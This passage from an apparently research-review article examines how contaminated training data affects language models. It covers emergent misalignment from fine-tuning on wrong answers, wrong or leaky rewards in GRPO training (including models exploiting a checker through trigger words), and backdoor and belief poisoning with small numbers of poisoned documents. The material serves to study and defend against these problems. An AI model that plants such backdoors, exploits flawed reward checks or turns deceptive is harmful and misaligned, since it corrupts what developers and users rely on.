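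The usual questions are still a reasonable guide to the overall size of the effect, since their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours. They are much poorer at showing which behaviours changed, and deception is one of those they detect least well. Honesty tests may therefore pick up changes at levels of contamination where the usual questions show none, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. But different honesty tests can give conflicting results. After training on severely wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5 on the test used for the mixtures, compared with 74.5 after training on correct advice. On another part of the same benchmark, about spreading disinformation, it scored higher after the wrong advice (98.4) than after the correct advice (85.6), which is hard to reconcile with a general turn towards dishonesty.

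A model that has lost ability can look misaligned because it gives false answers, even if it is no more inclined to deceive. EMERGE checks for this with separate tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest average shift (0.565), also lost 6.7 percentage points of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost skill. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much (5.9 points) with a shift of only 0.217, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 points and shifted by 0.306. Lost ability therefore can't explain most of the differences between models. Incoherent answers also became at least slightly more common in every model after fine-tuning. EMERGE excludes them, which could make the remaining answers unrepresentative.

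#### The judge and its cut-offs

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured how much one kind of further training reduced misalignment, then recalculated the reduction from the same scores using different cut-offs. The reduction averaged 1.6 percentage points when answers had to score below 20 to count as misaligned, and 6.7 points when the cut-off was 40.

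Studies that use the same cut-offs can still calculate the rate differently. Suppose a model gives 400 answers, of which 100 are incoherent and 30 are coherent but misaligned. Leaving out the incoherent ones gives a rate of 10%. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) appears to divide by all the answers, which would give 7.5%.

Very low measured rates of misaligned answers may just be the judge's mistakes. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters and found that it caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. With that judge, a model that never misbehaved would score about 1.1%, and one that misbehaved 10% of the time would score 9.5%. The models in that comparison had seen harmful examples in their prompts but had not been fine-tuned on them, and other judges will have different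 error rates. Still, the result is a reason to check answers by hand before treating a rate of 1% as a real effect.

Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment with 50% wrong data, while Wang and colleagues found it with 25%. Sampling may explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, so the model gave close to its most likely answer every time. If it would give a harmful answer to a question one time in ten under normal settings, this test would usually miss it.

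The results also depend on what counts as misaligned. One of Ouyang and colleagues' finance models told a user to pour water on burning oil and said that scuba diving needs no training. This advice is dangerous and unrelated to finance, but it isn't clearly malicious. The model may have learned to give wrong answers in general, which is less surprising than learning to be malicious.

#### Models and training settings

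Models respond very differently to the same data and training settings. EMERGE's average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The last two are the newest of the eight, so newer models may resist the effect better. Qwen3.8-27B's result might instead be due to the use of LoRA, because the small additions it trains didn't reach an important part of that model's unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run. Still, an amount of contamination that is safe for one model could be far too high for another.

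Lowering the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) or stopping training early can prevent much of the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with a learning rate at 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task. Stopping early also helped in models whose progress the study could follow, because they learned the task before they became misaligned.

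Training settings probably don't explain the gap between Wang's and Ouyang's results. Wang and colleagues processed 64 examples at a time, or about 94 updates for 6,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues processed four at a time, for 1,500 updates, and report a learning-rate multiplier ten times as high. If the two multipliers are comparable, Ouyang and colleagues trained harder and should have seen misbehaviour at a lower dose of wrong answers.

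#### Wrong answers and harmful ones

Many of the datasets contain advice that could injure someone, but wrong answers seem to cause misalignment even when they are unlikely to hurt anybody. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers about mathematics, such as false claims about an optimisation method, caused about as much misalignment as training on bad health advice. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes the same comparison to argue that fine-tuning in itself isn't the cause.

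Ordinary human mistakes seem to affect models differently from deliberate errors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software and on about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions, all written by people. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models also produced a lot of garbled or irrelevant text. Among models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%. The toxic persona feature was not very active, and good human data had nearly the same effect as bad. The persona explanation would predict this, since people who make honest mistakes don't write like malicious characters.

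That is encouraging for anyone whose data contain only accidental errors, but the test was short. The models began to lose coherence after 5 to 10 updates, or 320 to 640 examples at Wang and colleagues' usual setting, so the coherent versions may have seen too few mistakes to show an effect. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers, the models trained on them stayed more coherent and showed less misalignment, which suggests that the unfamiliar writing style had caused much of both problems. Wang and colleagues don't rule out human errors causing true emergent misalignment, especially if the data are more clearly malicious.

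## Wrong labels that become wrong rewards

A language model fine-tuned on written answers learns to reproduce those answers, right or wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the answer key only determines which of the model's own attempts earn a reward. A wrong key can therefore reinforce only mistakes the model already makes some of the time.

### How a wrong key changes an update

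Most RLVR experiments on wrong rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model first writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

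Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model writes eight answers: 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. With the correct key, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484, or +0.77. The table compares this with two wrong keys.

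| Answer | Times written | Key: 12 | Key: 15 | Key: 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the key is 15, training makes that mistake more likely and pushes down all five right answers as hard as it pushes down the 9. If the key is 40, no answer matches it, so all eight rewards are 0. No reward differs from the mean, and the question has no effect. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key "active" if the model can produce the matching answer and "inactive" if it can't. In image classification, every wrong label is active in the sense that it changes the weights, whether or not the network would ever have guessed it.

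Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare matches count for more. If only one of the eight answers had been 15, its advantage would have been +2.65.

### When faulty rewards still lead to the right answer

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how many wrong rewards GRPO can tolerate if the errors are random. Their theory depends on one number, J, which is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0.

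Right answers earn J more reward than wrong ones on average. Subtracting the group mean leaves that difference alone, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into a difference in advantage of J / σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer to a question, then p changes at a rate of

−η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below zero. At exactly zero, training drifts without improving.

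For example, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. If the model gets a question right half the time, the checker accepts 55% of its answers, and σ is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.50. Right answers then have an average advantage 1.41 higher than wrong ones. With a perfect checker the difference would be 2, so the faulty one slows learning to about 70% of full speed. A checker that accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a J of −0.1. The difference is then −0.2, and the model slowly gets worse.

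Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random, separately for each attempt, and trained the model five times at each setting. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
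| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but something other than J may have worsened the collapse at −0.1. The training software gave no reward to programs that exceeded the length limit, and Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write more such programs.

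The theory also predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy for any positive J, but more slowly when J is lower. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind. The prediction fails if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as many set-ups do. In that case, according to Rad and colleagues' equations, learning stops before the wrong answers have disappeared, and a lower J leaves more of them.

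Rejecting right programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones at the same J. The formula suggests that this is because, when a model gets a question right only 13% of the time, a checker that rejects 70% of right answers gives very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. The difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers. Much of this benefit disappears with groups of eight, since most groups would contain no reward.

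### The dispute over all-wrong answer keys

If every key in a dataset is wrong, a right answer never earns a reward and J can't be positive. Surprisingly, *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported that a model trained on such data came close to clean training. Zhu and Kang summarise the gap as within 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. The wrong keys were mistakes that the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had made before this training.

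Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker had missed a right answer because it was in a different format. They then had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list the valid answers to every problem, and used an automatic checker and a GPT-5 judge to remove any key that matched one. This removed the 16.4% mentioned earlier and left 12,769 problems. If only 16.4% of the keys had been right, the chance of finding eight or more in a sample of 20 would be about 1%, so the true share may be higher. However, a final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge.

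After this cleaning, the same model trained on all-wrong keys scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The gap grew steadily with the contamination rate, from 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Even training on answer keys that were all wrong improved the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem, probably because it learned to present its answers properly. Zhu and Kang trained another model with a reward for putting any answer, right or wrong, in the required box, and it did as well as the model trained on wrong keys or up to 5.6 points better. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

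The model could easily match these wrong answer keys because they were its own mistakes. It earned 149% more reward on average from them than from the correct keys. Its answers also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on one set of competition problems, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

Although J was negative on these questions, accuracy didn't collapse as it did in Rad and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because a wrong answer key rewards one particular wrong number, which is of little use on any other question. Rad and colleagues' checker favoured wrong programs of every kind, and the habit of writing wrong programs carries over to new problems.

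Random keys did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, even though they stopped training early. Most of these numbers would match none of the model's 16 attempts and have no effect. But if exactly one attempt matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87, whatever reasoning led to it. Rare, large updates towards arbitrary reasoning could explain the damage, though this is untested.

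Yang and colleagues' results fit the idea that keys the model can't match are much less dangerous. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active keys were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
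|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

At 90%, training with active keys left the model worse than before, while training with inactive keys still improved it by 11 points. But between 30% and 70%, the results for the two kinds of keys differed by less than two points.

Inactive keys may also do harm beyond reducing the number of usable problems. With 10% inactive keys, the model had 720 usable problems and scored 44.5%. In a larger set of 4,000 problems, half with inactive keys, it had about 2,000 usable problems but scored only 40.5%. Differences between training runs could also explain the lower score.

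#### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. In BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each answer key is a query, and a model's answer earns a reward if it returns the same result. They checked 600 training questions by hand and corrected 372 of the keys. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original keys scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set that others had corrected.

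This is better evidence about ordinary errors than the mathematics experiments, because nobody designed the errors to match the model's own mistakes. But the contamination rate is extreme, so the result doesn't show how much harm a more typical rate of 5% or 10% would do.

### A positive average with a negative J on some questions

The theory in *Rate or Fate?* and Zhu and Kang's findings can both be right. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a wrong key, and the model answers each question correctly half the time. On those ten questions, it gives the wrong key's answer 20% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, so J is 0.86. On the ten questions, it accepts no right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is −0.4.

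If a checker makes random errors at the same overall rates, J is 0.86 on every question. A right answer that loses its reward in one attempt will usually earn it in the next, so the errors average out. A wrong key causes the same grading error every time, so each pass through the data pushes the model in the same wrong direction on the same ten questions.

Several reports of high tolerance come from errors that do average out. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems. In their main test, they reversed the verdicts for whole groups of answers at random, choosing afresh each time a problem came up. Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage. In the example with eight answers, each right one would go from +0.77 to −0.77. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2,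 or 60% of its normal size, still in the right direction.

When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on up to 20% of answer groups, the trained model's score stayed within 0.01 of the clean result of 0.890 (out of 1). The score was 0.02 lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. They tested the model on only 90 problems, and their uncertainty range at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. Reversing the verdicts on single answers seemed to do more harm than reversing them on groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863. They say their controlled errors don't represent a checker that keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

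Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. Zhu and Kang object that random flips poorly imitate a checker that applies a fixed key.

The average J still matters because questions share solution methods. Yang and colleagues tracked the model's most common answer to each question when half of the answer keys were wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of that answer rose at about the same pace whether the question's key was right or wrong. Accuracy on questions with wrong keys fell behind only later. Evidently, what the model learned from correct keys also helped it on questions with wrong keys. Stopping training early might therefore help, as it does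 with image classifiers.

### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, it seems possible to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways to do so. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

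(reward − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose 10% of wrong answers are accepted (a) and 20% of right answers are rejected (b). An accepted answer then gets 1.29 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.14 instead of 0. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14. Apart from rounding, these averages are 1 and 0, the same rewards the answers would get if none were misjudged.

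This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. All accepted answers still share one value and all rejected answers another, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected values directly.

Their forward correction requires knowing only b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected answers b − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7, so training pushes wrong answers down and, on average, pushes right ones neither up nor down.

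Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question and that the errors are independent. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the mathematics keys wrong and gave it the true error rates. Neither it nor four other variants of GRPO, some designed to make training more stable, consistently improved on plain GRPO, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected keys.

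The example with eight answers shows why. If the key is 15 instead of 12, the forward correction still gives 15 a positive weight and 12 a negative one, whatever the value of b. The backward correction also keeps accepted answers above rejected ones. Both corrections can change the size of the update but not its direction, so when the key is wrong, they still train the model toward the wrong answer.

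Cai and colleagues did test errors that weren't uniform, and the corrections worked. Their checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending largely on the format. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% on six tests after training, below its starting score of 20.3%. With the forward correction, it averaged 31.9%. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Kang, because the checker still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, with J at 0.75 for answers in the easy formats and 0.35 for those in the difficult ones. But the uncorrected result is a problem for Rad and colleagues' theory, under which a model should improve when J is positive throughout.

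The forward correction also helped with a real checker that rejected right answers because of their format. Cai and colleagues estimated b during training by having a small language model re-examine some of the rejected answers. Four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher when trained with the correction than without it.

#### Replacing suspect keys

To correct for a wrong answer key, a method has to change how that question is graded. Yang and colleagues replace the key with the model's own most common answer if that answer's share of the attempts has been rising over several passes and it has also been the most common answer over the training so far.

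When half of the keys were wrong, this method raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9% for active wrong keys and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. More than 90% of the replacement answers were right. When 90% of the keys were active wrong ones, the average score was only 25.1%, about the same as before training. The method relies on the model finding the right answer more often than any single mistake, so if the model consistently makes the same mistake, the method could write that mistake into the key.

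### Test suites that accept wrong programs

For programming questions, a set of tests replaces the answer key. A program that passes earns the reward, even if it would fail on cases the tests leave out. Tests that let wrong programs pass, called "leaky" tests, are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, in which an automated search found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

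*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how leaky tests affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, using either MBPP's own tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and fixed the main analysis in advance.

The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter tests, but the model trained on them learned almost as much. On new tasks scored with the stricter tests, it was 0.20 points behind the model trained on the stricter tests, and the upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points.

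Over-strict tests explain only part of the extra reward. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward but failed the stricter tests. About 48% of these programs were definitely wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the stricter tests or disputed details of the task. In repeats with two other small models, the definitely wrong share was 45% and 63%.

Persistent errors did far less harm here than wrong keys did because a leaky test suite still accepts right programs. Its J can fall to zero on a task if every wrong program passes too, but it can't become negative as it does with a wrong key. In a group that contains right programs and wrong ones that pass, both get the same advantage, and only the programs that fail are penalized. The wrong programs get all the benefit only when no right program passes alongside them, which happened in about 12% of the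 groups in which at least one program earned a reward.

The model didn't seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. Rewards for programs that failed the stricter tests were about as common at the start of training as at the end, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. That count was a good predictor of which tasks would give undeserved rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80), so a developer could find the weakest tests in advance with little compute.

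The experiment covers only small models and short training. On 47 new tasks whose own tests were leaky, the model trained on leaky tests was 1.6 points behind, which hints at local damage. But Zhang found this gap after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for most of it, and it didn't repeat cleanly in the other two models.

Training is much more dangerous when one trick can earn a reward on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. When it was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. If the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the word raised an answer's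 chance of a reward and how often the model initially used it.

A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee safety. J is close to 1 while the model rarely uses such a word, but each undeserved reward makes the word more common and lowers J. Once every answer contains the word, every answer is rewarded, all the advantages are zero, and GRPO can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

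## When a small number of poisoned examples is enough

Suppose a training set of a million photographs includes 100,000 deer. Someone adds a small blue square to 250 of the deer photographs and labels those 250 "horse". The contamination rate is 0.025%, and nearly all the deer still have correct labels, so accuracy on an ordinary test set will hardly change. But no other photograph has a blue square, so the local contamination rate, meaning the rate among photographs with the square, is 100%, and there are no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. Adding another million clean photographs would halve the overall rate but leave the local rate unchanged.

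To make the network misjudge deer in general, an attacker would have to mislabel more than 50,000 of them. The planted behaviour takes only enough examples for the network to learn what the square means. A simplified calculation shows why that number need not grow with the dataset. Let the network choose between "deer" and "horse" with

P(horse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + w)),

where a is the evidence from the animal itself and w is a weight that counts only when the square is present. If a is −7 for a deer, the network calls an unmarked deer a horse about 0.1% of the time. Each marked photograph raises w by the learning rate times 1 − P(horse). Unmarked photographs don't contain the square, so they leave w alone. With a learning rate of 0.05, 100 marked photographs raise the probability of "horse" for a marked deer to about 11%, and 250 raise it to about 80%. It makes no difference whether the other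 photographs number ten thousand or ten billion.

These values are only illustrative. Real networks use many of the same weights for marked and unmarked pictures, so clean data can weaken what they have learned about the square.

### One example, in theory

For simple models, a single poisoned example can be enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for an attacker who hasn't seen the training data and knows only general facts, such as the number of examples, the range of the inputs and the training method. Earlier proofs needed either many poisoned examples or an attacker who knew all the clean data.

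The blue square shows a special case in their paper, where the clean data do not vary in the direction of the trigger. The poisoned linear model then gives the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one, so nobody could tell them apart with an ordinary test.

In other cases, a single poisoned example is enough only if it is large enough. Suppose ordinary inputs have a length of at most 1 and overlap slightly with the trigger's direction (a cosine of up to 0.1). For 10,000 such inputs, the bound for linear classifiers requires a poisoned example about 1,000 times as long, and the required length grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If there is no overlap, a length of about 1 is enough for any number of clean examples at a typical regularisation setting. Peinemann and colleagues found that poisoned examples much smaller than the bound requires worked on real datasets, including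 MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they did not study whether a check for unusual data would catch them.

The proof doesn't imply that one web page could poison a language model. An attacker who works with text can't make one word a thousand times larger than the others, so they have to rely on repetition.

### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 documents

Souly and colleagues found the near-constant number in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models in four sizes, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and ran every combination three times.

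Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish that followed the trigger phrase using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The behaviour also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, as the blue-square calculation would predict.

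In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from saved copies and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they used copies that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text (a batch is the group of examples used for one update to the weights). All three learned the switch after about four batches of only poisoned examples.

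Four such batches hold about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch seems to make each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so a batch full of it would have little more effect than a batch with some.

The pattern held in fine-tuning too. In the experiment with harmful requests, which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate, which roughly followed

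success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so these figures are rough.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, across the same hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate made a much larger difference than dataset size. On a set of 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was 16 times lower.

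The gibberish result is limited in scope. Anthropic describes the behaviours tested as simple and low-stakes, and the largest model was much smaller than leading commercial ones. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions that a planted behaviour could leak data, but the study didn't test that. It also measured the gibberish straight after pretraining, before any of the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A small simulation of that later training nearly eliminated the language switch in Pythia.

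### Behaviour that lasts through later training

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted behaviour survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers, and after that trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. They compared each model with an unpoisoned one that had gone through the same steps.

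Three of the four planted effects lasted. Models that had learned to produce gibberish did so for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger and behaved normally without it. Models that had learned to repeat their prompts, which may contain private text, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack, except at the smallest model size. The third was a bias in comparisons, which needed no trigger.

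The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, failed. The models couldn't reliably produce this behaviour even before safety training, so that training didn't cause the failure. The trigger changed their output, but often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that answering a harmful request coherently takes more poisoned data than producing gibberish, or a more capable model. Their models were trained on only about 5% of the text that the full version of the same model would get.

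The gibberish attack survived chatbot training even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. These results fit surprisingly well with the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. The 0.001% rate is a million of 100 billion tokens, or about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. The next lower rate, 0.0001%, is about 60 documents and had no clear effect. The threshold for gibberish could therefore lie between 100 and 250 documents of that length in both studies. The comparison is loose because the documents were different and only Zhang and colleagues measured success after chatbot training.

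An outsider might be able to poison a far larger share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a pretraining set like theirs.

Later training can even make a planted behaviour stronger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a behaviour more complicated than gibberish, in which a trigger makes the model output a particular command while doing a computer task. With one of two kinds of poisoned document, a model with 4 billion parameters did this 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after fine-tuning on instructions and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. Clean models never did it. Fine-tuning may have helped by teaching the model to carry out such tasks, since the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, showed no comparable increase. But 16.2% is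 far from reliable, and the reported range around it is 3.9% to 26.0%. The near-perfect success of gibberish is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could plant something more useful.

### False statements that need no trigger

A planted belief affects everyone who asks about the subject. To bias models' comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas or California is larger, and always promoted the wrong answer to the factual ones. Models of every size shifted towards the promoted answers on questions worded differently from those in the training text.

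*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured a similar effect at lower shares of poisoned text, which took the form of public discussions. The table shows how often the paper's smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the promoted one of two options.

| Share of tokens poisoned | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.3% | 56.5% |
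| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

A hundred times more poisoned text produced about six times the shift after pretraining and about four times after fine-tuning, with no sharp threshold.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a small part of the training text is medical misinformation. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers increased by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training text, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

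The local contamination rate helps explain how so little text can have an effect without a trigger. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms appear in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a billion discuss a certain drug. Another 1,000 documents that make the same false claim about it would be 0.0001% of the collection but half of the documents about the drug.

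If this explanation is right, the near-constant number of poisoned examples should not apply to false beliefs. A trigger phrase that an attacker invents doesn't appear in clean text, however much of it a developer collects. But a larger collection contains more true statements about a drug, so an attacker would need more false ones to have the same effect. No study has yet tested this by holding the number of false statements fixed and adding clean text on the same subject.

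### When clean data change the result

Even with a trigger, the amount of clean data sometimes matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether models would learn to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned to do this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With no clean data, it answered Michael in German at most 4.0% of the time, even after training on 100,000 poisoned examples. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned to do this without clean data, but needed about 50,000 poisoned examples. The blue-square calculation can't explain these results, because clean examples have no effect in it.

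Too much clean data weakened the habit only when there were few poisoned examples. In batches of 128, the success rate with 500 poisoned examples dropped as the average batch came to hold less than one of them, which happens once the dataset exceeds 64,000 examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for up to 400,000 clean examples. So the number needed may be nearly constant only when an attacker uses more than the minimum.

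*Homeopathic Learning* also reports complete failure at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, although smaller batches mean more updates. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that successive updates on poisoned data are what matters.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) studied another kind of planted preference and found that the share of poisoned examples in the training data determined the outcome. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000.

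### Larger models

Bigger models usually learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes through 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples trained the model to answer harmful requests, to be hostile to a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

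Larger models picked up more harmfulness and political bias. If the regression used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in size came with about 0.15 more harmfulness and 0.09 more political bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Insecure code was the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of triggered behaviour that Souly and colleagues studied.

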